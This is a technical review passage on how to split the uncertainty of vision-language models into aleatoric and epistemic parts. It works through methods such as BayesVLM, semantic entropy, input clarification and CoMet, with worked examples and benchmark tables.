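| Dataset | CLIP | Temperature scaling | Test-time augmentation | BayesVLM |
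|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59 | 5.51 | 9.63 | 4.22 |
| Food-101 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 4.18 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31 | 3.07 | 5.27 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.20 | 4.80 | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| UCF101 | 11.52 | 3.61 | 11.75 | 3.57 |
| SUN397 | 8.71 | 2.67 | 9.92 | 2.06 |

BayesVLM has the lowest error in every row, although the UCF101 result is effectively a tie with temperature scaling (another table in the paper gives 3.77 instead of 3.57). Accuracy barely changed, except on UCF101, where it rose from 59.8% to 61.4%. BayesVLM and temperature scaling had about the same average log-penalty for the true label.

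BayesVLM's advantage shrinks with other models. For a larger OpenCLIP, it was best on four of the seven datasets, and temperature scaling did clearly better on SUN397 (1.48 against 3.89). SigLIP's training data is not public, so BayesVLM used LAION-400M instead, and it was worse calibrated than the unmodified model on four of the seven datasets. A substitute dataset does not always hurt, since replacing LAION-400M with another caption dataset, CC12M, left most of the OpenCLIP results similar or slightly better. However, heavily blurring the substitute images raised ECE on Food-101 from 1.69 to 11.52.

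Once the Gaussians have been computed, BayesVLM adds little running time. The increase was 4.7% for the smaller CLIP and 0.35% for the largest.

These calibration figures don't test EU, because ECE depends only on the probability of the chosen label. The paper's active-learning experiments come closer to testing it. Baumann and colleagues used BALD and a related score, EPIG, to pick training pictures from a mixture of styles such as art, clip art and product photographs. Both scores generally gave better models than random choice or selection by entropy alone. Selection by entropy combined with similarity to the test set matched their accuracy on two of the target styles.

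### Class descriptions learned from a few examples

Users with a handful of labelled pictures per class often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed CLIP. *BayesAdapter* (Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2024) starts from an adapter called CLAP, which treats the text embedding of each class description as an adjustable vector. CLAP moves these vectors to fit the labelled pictures, with a penalty for moving far from CLIP's original embeddings. *BayesAdapter* shows that the resulting vectors are the single most probable setting in a Bayesian model whose prior is a Gaussian around the original embeddings.

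BayesAdapter learns a Gaussian distribution over the class vectors instead of a single set of them. Training adjusts the mean and gives each class its own variance. To classify an image, BayesAdapter draws several sets of class vectors, computes the softmax probabilities for each set and averages them. The prior standard deviation is 0.01 per coordinate. For an image embedding of length 1, this gives each similarity a standard deviation of 0.01 as well, and an increase of that size multiplies a class's odds by about 2.7.

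On 11 datasets with between 1 and 32 labelled pictures per class, BayesAdapter had an average ECE of 4.15%, compared with 6.59% for CLAP, but its accuracy was slightly lower (69.5% against 70.2%). Morales-Álvarez and colleagues also measured the share of test images that each adapter classified with at least 99% confidence, on the condition that at least 99% of those classifications were right. The share was 13.4% for BayesAdapter and 7.1% for CLAP, rising to 21.9% and 12.5% with a stronger image encoder. No adapter met the accuracy condition with only one picture per class. On one of the datasets, training BayesAdapter took 6.5 seconds instead of 2.6 with one picture per class, and 42 seconds instead of 32 with 32 pictures.

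Each sampled set of class vectors can serve as an ensemble member, although the main experiments use only the averaged probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty computed from these members would measure how uncertain the class vectors remain given the labelled pictures and the prior. More labelled pictures of robins should reduce it. If the image encoder cannot distinguish two species, that failure would not show up as a wide posterior, because the encoder stays fixed.

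*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) instead computes a credal set, which is a set of class distributions that remain plausible. It derives aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from this set without averaging over members. The method also works with CLIP and SigLIP without retraining. In one example, human labellers disagreed over whether an animal in an ambiguous pose was a dog or a cat. CLIP's top label, cat, was wrong, but the credal set included the distribution of human labels.

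### Different wordings, worked through

CLIP users often write several templates for each class, such as "A photo of a {label}." and "A close-up photo of a {label}." They usually average the text embeddings of each class, which produces one classifier and removes the disagreement between templates. They can also keep each template as a separate classifier. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compared averaging embeddings with averaging the scores of separate classifiers. Averaging embeddings did better overall, losing at most 0.3 points of accuracy on two datasets and gaining 1 to 3 points on two others. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty requires applying the softmax to each template's scores before any averaging, so neither method works for that purpose.

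Suppose three templates give the following similarities for one photograph, in the order robin, sparrow, wren. The probabilities use the multiplier of 100.

| Template | Similarities | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a {label}. | 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.714 |
| A close-up photo of a {label}. | 0.25, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.047, 0.936, 0.017 | 0.274 |
| A {label} in the wild. | 0.26, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 1.017 |
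| Average prediction | | 0.391, 0.539, 0.069 | 0.885 |

TU is therefore 0.885, AU is 0.669 and EU is 0.216, about a quarter of the total. The calculation adds almost no compute, since the model encodes the image only once and the text embeddings can be stored for later photographs.

This EU measures sensitivity to wording. Treating it as ignorance requires assuming that a model which can recognise the bird would give the same answer for every reasonable description of it. But EU can be high even if CLIP has learned to link robins to the word "robin", because its predictions may also change with "close-up", a word whose captions accompany a particular kind of picture. EU can also be low when CLIP never learned the name of an unfamiliar species, because every template contains the same unhelpful name and may therefore produce the same wrong bird.

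### Softmax temperature changes the split

Multiplying the similarities by 100 is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 0.01. CLIP learned this temperature while training to match images to captions, not to separate AU from EU. The next table uses the same nine similarities with other temperatures.

| Temperature | Multiplier | TU | AU | EU | EU as share of TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.005 | 0.926 | 0.079 | 8% |
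| 0.01 | 100 | 0.885 | 0.669 | 0.216 | 24% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.780 | 0.429 | 0.352 | 45% |

The photograph, the embeddings and each template's ranking of the labels are the same in every row, yet the uncertainty looks overwhelmingly aleatoric at a temperature of 0.02 and nearly half epistemic at 0.005. A high temperature pushes every member towards equal probabilities, so their predictions converge and EU goes to zero. As the temperature approaches zero, each member puts all its probability on its top-ranked label, so EU depends only on which labels the members rank first. In this example EU would approach 0.462, or two-thirds of TU, and the remaining third would come from the tie in the third template.

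Adjusting the temperature to improve calibration therefore also changes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. EU values from models with different temperatures are not comparable, and a claim that most of CLIP's uncertainty is aleatoric means little without the temperature. This applies whether the members come from an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation, since their similarities all pass through the same softmax.

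### Different crops of the image

Another method, test-time augmentation, keeps the model and the wording fixed and alters the picture, for example by cropping or flipping it. Each altered version gives one prediction. The image encoder has to run once per version, which takes a lot of computation. In Baumann and colleagues' comparison, test-time augmentation raised the computation per image for the smaller CLIP from 8.83 billion to 688 billion operations, almost 80 times as much.

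Cropping can raise or lower accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs in which many objects are small or off-centre, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 38.7%. Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain to a better chance that one of the 64 crops contains an informative part of the picture. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 88.5%, possibly because cropping made the objects unrecognisable.

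Predictions from different crops disagree when the answer depends on which part of the picture is visible. If one crop contains the bird and another only the fence, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is high even for a model that recognises the species perfectly. Ayhan and Berens (2018), whom Baumann and colleagues cite, used test-time augmentation to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, so the same disagreement can be called either aleatoric or epistemic. Flips and small shifts that leave the bird fully visible are easier to defend as a test of the model, but they show only whether it responds consistently to those changes.

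### Scores that need only one prediction

Methods that use several predictions compete with one minus the top probability, a score that needs only a single prediction. For the first template in the example, it is 1 − 0.705 = 0.295. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, call this baseline Maximum Concept Matching and found it hard to outperform. Across 13 image datasets, it detected CLIP's errors with an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.802 for entropy. It did worst on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that CLIP labelled with only 35.8% accuracy, where its AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.743 for BayesVLM.

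ViLU itself is a trained error predictor. It takes the image embedding, the text embedding of the label CLIP chose, and a weighted mixture of all the candidate labels' embeddings, with weights that depend on the image. A small network turns these into a probability that CLIP's answer is wrong. For training it needs examples on which CLIP's answer is known to be right or wrong, so unlike TU, AU and EU it uses the truth directly. It doesn't split the uncertainty into two parts. The AUROC figures for seven of the datasets are:

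| Dataset | One minus top probability | BayesVLM | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.915 |
| Caltech101 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.967 |
| Flowers102 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.987 |
| OxfordPets | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| Food101 | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.895 |

Lafon and colleagues also report FPR95. They set the threshold so that a score flags 95% of the cases it should flag, then measure the share of the other cases that it flags by mistake. Averaged over the 13 datasets, FPR95 was 70.6% for one minus the top probability, 65.1% for BayesVLM and 29.9% for ViLU.

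Most of the improvement on ImageNet came from giving the predictor the label CLIP had chosen. With the image embedding alone, AUROC was 0.787, below the baseline. Adding the chosen label's embedding raised it to 0.888, and adding the mixture of candidates raised it to 0.895. Presumably the predictor learns which labels CLIP tends to confuse. For example, ViLU caught CLIP's mistake when it labeled a container ship "ocean liner", but the baseline missed it.

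ViLU overtakes the baseline with labels for about 2.5% of the ImageNet training examples. Its advantage nearly disappears without labels from the dataset it is tested on. When Lafon and colleagues trained it only on CC12M's captions and tested it on 12 other datasets, its average FPR95 was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for one minus the top probability. Their figures show ViLU ahead on eight datasets and behind on four, although they write that it was better on all 12. On one of those four, a set of car photographs, its FPR95 was 84.1% against 73.4%.

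## Splitting the uncertainty of generated answers

The formula sums over a fixed list of labels, which a CLIP user writes out in advance. A generative VLM has no such list. When asked to name the bird in a photograph, it can produce "robin", "It's a robin." or any other string of tokens. *COMET* (Chun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this answer space unbounded. Its outcomes can't be enumerated, so nobody can compute an ordinary entropy over them. Many of the strings also mean the same thing, so token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024).

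Before splitting the uncertainty, one therefore has to decide what counts as one outcome.

### Options, whole sequences and meanings

The simplest fix is to make the question multiple-choice. The prompt lists four options, and the user takes the model's probabilities for the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescales them to sum to one. This gives a distribution over four labels, so the formula works as it does for CLIP. As with CLIP, any answer missing from the list gets no probability. The list can also help the model, since one that could never have named an unfamiliar species may still pick it out of four options.

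Another approach keeps the free-form answer and scores the whole sequence by multiplying its token probabilities. This makes long answers look uncertain just because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer scores 0.64 and a ten-token answer 0.11. Dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens gives both answers the same score, equivalent to 0.8 per token. Summing the probabilities of all possible answers is infeasible, so *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes sampling a few and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. But an entropy over these sequences still counts "robin" and "It's a robin." as different answers.

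Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on text-only language models, but nothing in the calculation depends on the kind of input. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Compare each new answer with one representative of every existing group. If each of the two entails the other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches none, it starts a new one. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes this procedure, in which a language model or a smaller entailment model makes the comparison.
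3. Give each group, or semantic cluster, a probability by adding up the probabilities of its answers.
4. Compute the entropy over the clusters.

When the token probabilities are unavailable, counting is enough. If cluster $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the score as

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \ln \frac{n_k}{n}$$

Suppose a VLM gives ten differently worded answers about a bird, of which six mean robin, three sparrow and one wren. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is $\ln 10$, or 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten answers. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.898 nats.

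The uncertainty estimate depends on how the answers are clustered. "It's a European robin" entails "It's a robin", but not the other way round, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts them in separate clusters and overstates the uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues found this problem with a question about the launch of a television service. Some answers gave the year and others the exact day, and the method wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Clustering can also group answers that should be kept apart. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, describes a case where "brain" and "central nervous system" ended up in one cluster, although the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames.

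Even so, grouping answers by meaning made wrong ones much easier to detect. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over sequences. The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities. OATML estimates that the method takes about ten times as much computation as simply answering the question.

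### One model, one distribution

Semantic entropy requires several answers, while the formula requires several members, each of which is a whole predictive distribution. Ten answers from one model are ten draws from the same distribution, so together they estimate only one member, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

With one member, the average prediction is the same as the member's own prediction:

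$$\text{TU} = 0.898, \qquad \text{AU} = 0.898, \qquad \text{EU} = 0$$

More answers would make these estimates more accurate, but EU would remain zero whether the model had seen a million robins or none.

Treating each answer as a member gives the reverse result. Each member then puts all its probability on one bird and has zero entropy, so AU is 0 and EU is 0.898. Similarly, if a model asked to predict a fair coin answers heads half the time and tails half the time, all of its uncertainty would appear to be epistemic.

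Splitting the answers into batches doesn't help either. Suppose the first five answers are four robins and a sparrow, and the other five are two robins, two sparrows and a wren. The batches have entropies of 0.500 and 1.055, which gives an AU of 0.778 and an apparent EU of 0.120. The apparent EU is sampling noise, and it shrinks towards zero as the batches grow.

Semantic entropy depends only on one model's distribution, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes, so it cannot distinguish the blurred bird from the unfamiliar species. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the zero epistemic uncertainty shows only that a single fixed setting of the parameters cannot express this kind of uncertainty, so the model may still lack a great deal of knowledge.

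Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The formula counts all of the resulting entropy as aleatoric. That name is awkward, because one would expect arbitrary answers from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

To get an EU above zero, something other than the random choice of tokens has to vary.

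### A panel of models

The closest equivalent to an ensemble is a panel of different VLMs. Each model answers the question several times, and the user groups the answers from all the models into one shared set of clusters, so that "robin" is the same outcome for every model. The fractions of a model's answers that fall in each cluster form a distribution, which serves as one member of the ensemble.

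Suppose one model answers "robin" nine times out of ten and "sparrow" once, and a second model does the reverse. Their average distribution is 50/50, so total uncertainty (TU) is 0.693. Each model has an entropy of 0.325, so the average entropy, which is the aleatoric uncertainty (AU), is also 0.325. The remaining 0.368 is epistemic uncertainty (EU). Pooling all 20 answers and computing their semantic entropy would give only the total of 0.693, without separating it into AU and EU.

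Sampling too few answers per model makes EU too high. Two batches from the same model produced an apparent EU of 0.120. Using too few models has the opposite effect, as Christensen and colleagues showed, making EU too low on average. A sensible check is to compute the apparent EU between batches from a single model and see whether the panel's value is clearly larger.

Vashurin and colleagues use a group of four models that accept images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Gemma-4-E4B-it, Phi-4-multimodal-instruct and MiniCPM-o-4.5. They acknowledge that such a group only approximates samples from a posterior. As with a set of downloaded CLIP models, EU also reflects differences in the models' design and training data. For text questions, they also fine-tuned several versions of one model, which is closer to the theory but requires access to the weights.

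Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, tried a substitute for an ensemble of different models that takes less compute. They used one model, ChatGPT, and formed the five ensemble members by giving it five different sets of solved examples in the prompt. This method failed to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones on AmbigQA, a collection of questions that people have labeled as one or the other. The average measured aleatoric uncertainty (AU) was 0.13 for both groups.

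### Clarified versions of the question

Hou and colleagues then varied the question itself. "Who is the president of this country?" has no single answer until somebody names the country. In their method, a language model writes several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and the model under test answers each clarified question. Each clarification $C$ gives one member:

$$H(Y) = I(Y; C) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(Y \mid C = c_i)$$

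Hou and colleagues use the standard calculation but swap the labels. They call the mutual information aleatoric because disagreement between ensemble members here comes from the ambiguity of the question. They treat the average entropy that remains after clarification as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

A user might ask "What is that?" about the photograph of a bird on a fence. If the user means the bird, the model answers "robin" with a probability of 0.8 and "sparrow" with 0.2. If the user means the fence, it always answers "a fence". With both meanings equally likely, the average prediction is 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which has a total entropy of 0.943. The average entropy after clarification is 0.250. The difference of 0.693 is $\ln 2$, the uncertainty about which of the two things the user meant, but the usual labels would wrongly count it as the model's EU.

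The method detected ambiguous questions much better than semantic entropy did. Its AUROC was 0.717 against 0.549 on AmbigQA, and 0.813 against 0.660 on AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions that Hou and colleagues built. When the datasets' own clarifications replaced the generated ones, its AUROC rose to 0.898 on AmbigQA and 0.967 on AmbigInst. Most of the remaining error on these tests therefore came from the language model that wrote the clarifications, which often missed subtle ambiguities.

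They also used the total uncertainty to detect wrong answers. On 200 questions that people had typed into Google, its AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On 200 school mathematics problems, the total and semantic entropy were nearly level, at 0.897 and 0.882. The "clarifications" in this experiment were only rephrasings. Because the experiment used the total, it doesn't show whether either part detects errors on its own.

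The weak point is labeling the uncertainty that remains after clarification "epistemic". Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition and is valid only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues go further, arguing that some outcomes are random however clearly the question is asked. A perfect model asked about a fair coin still has 0.693 nats of uncertainty after any clarification, and calling that epistemic would lead its developers to try to reduce it by improving the model, which is impossible.

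This problem is common with images. The question "Which bird is this?" is clear even when the photograph is blurred. Any clarification of the question would still leave the answers divided between robin and sparrow, so all the uncertainty would be assigned to the "epistemic" term, although it comes from the photograph.

### Hints in the prompt

Another method keeps the question unchanged, adds a possible answer to the prompt, such as "One answer to this question is: sparrow," and checks whether the model's next answer copies the hint. This idea comes from Yadkori and colleagues (2024). *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models*, by Yang, Hao and colleagues, lists their work among the methods that vary the text before or after the question.

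"Name a bird that nests in Britain" has many correct answers, so even an ideal model's entropy is high. But "blackbird" is no less correct after someone else has said "robin". If each correct answer is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, an earlier answer carries no information about the next, and the answers of a model that had learned that distribution would not change when it was shown an earlier one. Any such change is therefore a departure from the true distribution, and one can measure it without knowing the right answer.

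A model that lacks the knowledge can copy from the prompt because language models tend to raise the probability of words that have just appeared there. A strong association learned in training between the question and an answer outweighs this effect, but without one, as with the unfamiliar species, the effect can determine the model's answer.

Each hint gives one member. Suppose that without a hint the model answers robin half the time and sparrow half the time. If the split stays even whichever bird the hint names, the members are identical and EU is zero. If the model gives the hinted answer nine times out of ten, EU is 0.368, by the same arithmetic as for the two-model panel. Semantic entropy is 0.693 in both cases.

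Inferring epistemic uncertainty (EU) from whether a model copies a hinted answer can fail in at least three ways. First, a model trained to be agreeable may copy the hint even when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Second, a model that has firmly learned a false answer will ignore the hint, so its EU will be low. Third, answers about a photograph of one particular bird are not independent draws, because they all concern the same fact. A person who cannot make out a blurred bird would therefore be right to lean towards robin after hearing that somebody else had identified one. Copying indicates ignorance only if the hint is uninformative and an ideal model would treat it that way.

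### Degrees of similarity instead of clusters

Semantic clustering treats any two answers as either the same or different, so "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" count as either one answer about the temperature or three. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clusters with degrees of similarity, in a method called Spectral Uncertainty.

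A text-embedding model turns each of the $n$ answers into a vector, and a function $k$ scores every pair of vectors, with 1 for identical ones and values near 0 for very different ones. The scores form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. The eigenvalues of $K/n$ are never negative and sum to one, so one can take their entropy as if they were probabilities. This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics:

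$$H_{\text{VN}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $k$, the eigenvalues are $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$. Identical answers give eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and an entropy of zero, while answers with nothing in common give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.325. Counting clusters is the special case in which every similarity is exactly 1 or 0. The non-zero eigenvalues are then the shares of the clusters, which for the ten bird answers are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

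Walha and colleagues combine this entropy with Hou and colleagues' clarifications. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications of each question, and the tested model answers each one ten times. The total uncertainty is the entropy of all the answers together, the "epistemic" part is the average entropy within a clarification, and the "aleatoric" part is the difference between the two. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", if the answers were always the New York Yankees when the clarification asks about teams and always Yogi Berra when it asks about players, all the uncertainty would come from the question.

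The tests covered two text-only tasks, ambiguity detection and error detection. For the two methods that split the uncertainty, ambiguity detection used the aleatoric part and error detection used the total. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Input clarification | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigQA | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
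| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| Ambiguity, AmbigInst | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Errors, Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 0.762 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| Errors, Natural Questions | LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.750 |

The gain is large on the artificial instructions and much smaller on real questions. With LLaMA 4 on AmbigQA, it is less than one point on a sample of 200 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Walha and colleagues did not test the epistemic part alone, so the error figures support the total uncertainty measure rather than its division into two parts. The uncertainty that remains after clarification is also still called "epistemic", and Vashurin and colleagues make the same objection here.

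A drawback of graded similarity is that it can understate uncertainty between related answers. "Robin" and "sparrow" both name small birds, so their embeddings may be close together, and a model whose answers are split between them would then get a lower uncertainty score than one whose answers are split between "robin" and "fence". If the question is which bird it is, both models are equally uncertain.

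### More than two parts

Models, clarifications, hints and wordings can all vary at once, and one need not lump their effects together. The chain rule of mutual information divides what two factors $A$ and $R$ jointly reveal about the answer $Y$ into what $A$ reveals and what $R$ adds once $A$ is known. The total then has three parts:

$$H(Y) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; R \mid A) + H(Y \mid A, R)$$

Additional factors add terms in the same way. Yang and colleagues propose this split as a general replacement for the aleatoric–epistemic pair. Each term is named after the factor that varied, so there is no need to classify it as aleatoric or epistemic.

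The experiment used two VLMs, artificial pictures of two objects, and the question "Which object is bigger?" The factor $A$ was the attribute used to identify the objects, as in "Is the green object bigger than the blue one?" or "Is the left object bigger than the right one?" The factor $R$ was the phrasing of the rest of the question. Six attributes, six phrasings and ten answers to each combination made 360 answers per picture. GPT-4o, given the correct information about the picture, sorted the answers into two outcomes, one for each object.

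Yang and colleagues then compared each part with the share of wrong answers for each picture:

| Part | Correlation with errors, InternVL-2-4B | Correlation with errors, LLaVA-1.6-7B | AUROC, InternVL-2-4B | AUROC, LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Phrasing | −0.37 | −0.31 | 0.253 | 0.364 |
| Remainder | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.486 | 0.476 |
| Total | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.587 | 0.609 |

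Total uncertainty predicts correctness poorly because it adds a useful part to a misleading one. Answers that changed with the attribute were often wrong, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the models' uneven skills, since a VLM may handle colours well and positions badly. Answers that changed with the phrasing were more often right. For InternVL, reversing the phrasing score would give an AUROC of 0.747, nearly as high as that of the attribute score.

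Fine-tuning each model on the 30% of its own answers with the lowest attribute uncertainty raised accuracy by 10 points for InternVL and 21 for LLaVA. Choosing the answers by phrasing uncertainty instead lowered accuracy by 23 points for InternVL and 20 for LLaVA.

Yang and colleagues gave mathematical word problems to a text-only model. The style of the prompt had a correlation of 0.46 with errors, while changing the names of the people and things in the problem had almost no relation to them (0.09). One could not have guessed this in advance, so finding out which part of the uncertainty to trust requires some examples with known answers.

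The size of each part also depends on the order of the factors. Take two attributes and two phrasings, and suppose the model picks the left object with these probabilities:

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Position | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The overall average is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.611, and every cell has an entropy of 0.325. Averaging over the phrasings gives 0.9 for colour and 0.5 for position. If the attribute comes first, it accounts for 0.102 of the entropy and the phrasing for 0.184. If the phrasing comes first, the two values swap. When the two factors are chosen independently, moving one later never reduces its share. Yang and colleagues advise putting a factor first if the other depends on it, but here neither does.

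### Separating missing information from ignorance

Vashurin and colleagues use three parts to repair the clarification methods. They distinguish the input $x$ that the model receives from the full input $z$ that the user had in mind, such as the complete question or the uncovered photograph. With several models $\theta$ and several guesses at $z$, the total divides into

$$H(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\big[H(q_{z,\theta})\big]}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\big[\text{KL}(q_{z,\theta} \,\|\, q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\text{KL}(q_\theta \,\|\, q)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

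Here $q_{z,\theta}$ is one model's prediction for one completed input, $q_\theta$ is that model's average over the completed inputs, and $q$ is the average over both completed inputs and models. The epistemic term is the ordinary EU between models, and the other two terms add up to the ordinary AU.

The system should ask for more information when specification uncertainty is high, and its developers should improve the model when epistemic uncertainty is high. Neither step reduces the residual uncertainty, so the system can avoid the risk it creates only by abstaining.

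The four probabilities in the table above can also describe two models (rows) and two completions of a partly hidden photograph (columns). Of the total uncertainty, 0.325 nats are then residual, 0.184 come from the hidden part of the picture, and 0.102 come from the difference between the models. The models deliberately come first here because this order keeps the epistemic term equal to the standard one.

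In their image tests, Vashurin and colleagues covered part of each photograph with grey masks. An image generator filled in the gaps in five different ways, and the four-model panel answered the question for each completed picture. One dataset, VQS, supplied 500 questions about 500 images. The other consisted of ImageNet photographs with the question "What is depicted in the picture?" The table gives the AUROC of each part of the uncertainty for distinguishing pictures with 30% masking from those with 10%, and for detecting wrong answers at 30% masking.

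| Part | More hidden, VQS | More hidden, ImageNet | Wrong answer, VQS | Wrong answer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.661 | 0.690 | 0.701 | 0.717 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.785 | 0.772 |
| Epistemic | 0.507 | 0.491 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
| Total | 0.549 | 0.545 | 0.790 | 0.776 |

Only the specification part responded to the missing pixels to a useful degree, and only its share of the total rose steadily as the masks on the ImageNet photographs grew. When Vashurin and colleagues applied the standard formula directly to the masked pictures, AU and EU both grew but their shares hardly changed, so a user could not have told that a better view of the object would help.

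The extra term did not clearly improve the detection of wrong answers. The total from the standard formula, which uses no completed pictures, had an AUROC of 0.802 on VQS and 0.774 on ImageNet, about the same as the three-part total. The epistemic part, which reflects disagreement among the four models, did somewhat worse than the residual part.

The masking result is also less independent than it looks, because the specification score is high when different completions lead to different answers, and an image generator can invent more when the hole is larger. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generated completions limits the quality of the estimates. They also show that some outside source of completions is unavoidable, because the same distribution of answers to $x$ can arise from a complete input with a random outcome or from an incomplete input with a fixed outcome.

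### How many answers the question allows

CoMet, Chun and colleagues' method, splits the uncertainty into two terms without generating any answers. The context term depends only on the question. "Is that a calico cat?" has two possible answers, while "What letter of the alphabet is on the bottle?" has 26. The multiplicity term reflects how many of those answers remain plausible to the model given the image.

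For a picture $x$, a question $t$ and a candidate answer $y$, let $m(y)$ be the probability that $y$ is a correct answer. Chun and colleagues assume that all $K$ candidates are equally likely before anyone considers the picture. Afterwards, each candidate's probability is proportional to $m(y)$. Instead of the usual entropy they use the Rényi-2 entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of squared probabilities and also has a version for continuous answer spaces. It splits neatly:

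$$u = \underbrace{\ln K}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{2\ln \overline{m} - \ln \overline{m^2}}_{\text{multiplicity}}$$

where $\overline{m}$ is the average of $m(y)$ over the candidates and $\overline{m^2}$ is the average of its square. The multiplicity term is never positive, so it acts as a deduction from the context term.

For the letter on the bottle, the context term is $\ln 26$, or 3.26. If exactly one letter matches, both averages are 1/26, the multiplicity term is −3.26 and the uncertainty is zero. If two letters match equally well, the multiplicity term is −2.56 and the uncertainty is 0.69. If the bottle is so badly lit that all 26 letters match equally well, the multiplicity term is zero and the uncertainty remains 3.26.

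In practice, a VLM supplies $m(y)$ by judging whether a candidate answer is correct, and the candidates come from the recorded answers to similar questions in an existing training dataset. Chun and colleagues then train a small add-on network to predict the two terms from the picture and the question. The trained network needs neither candidates nor sampled answers, so it avoids most of the computation that semantic entropy requires. They report that the network identifies likely errors more reliably than existing methods on several sets of visual questions, with versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

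The multiplicity term depends only on the relative sizes of the match probabilities. If the VLM gives one letter a 2% chance of being correct and every other letter 0%, the term is zero, as it would be if that chance were 100%. CLIP's softmax has the same limitation when none of the descriptions fits the picture.

Neither term corresponds to EU. The match probabilities come from one VLM, so a bottle too dark to read and an alphabet missing from the training data can produce the same 26 equal values.

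## Other quantities called aleatoric and epistemic

Many papers on VLMs use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for quantities that do not come from the mutual-information formula. Some of these quantities measure how rare an image is, and others measure how much one part of an image differs from the rest. One paper can call a quantity aleatoric while another calls a similar quantity epistemic.

### Embeddings with a width

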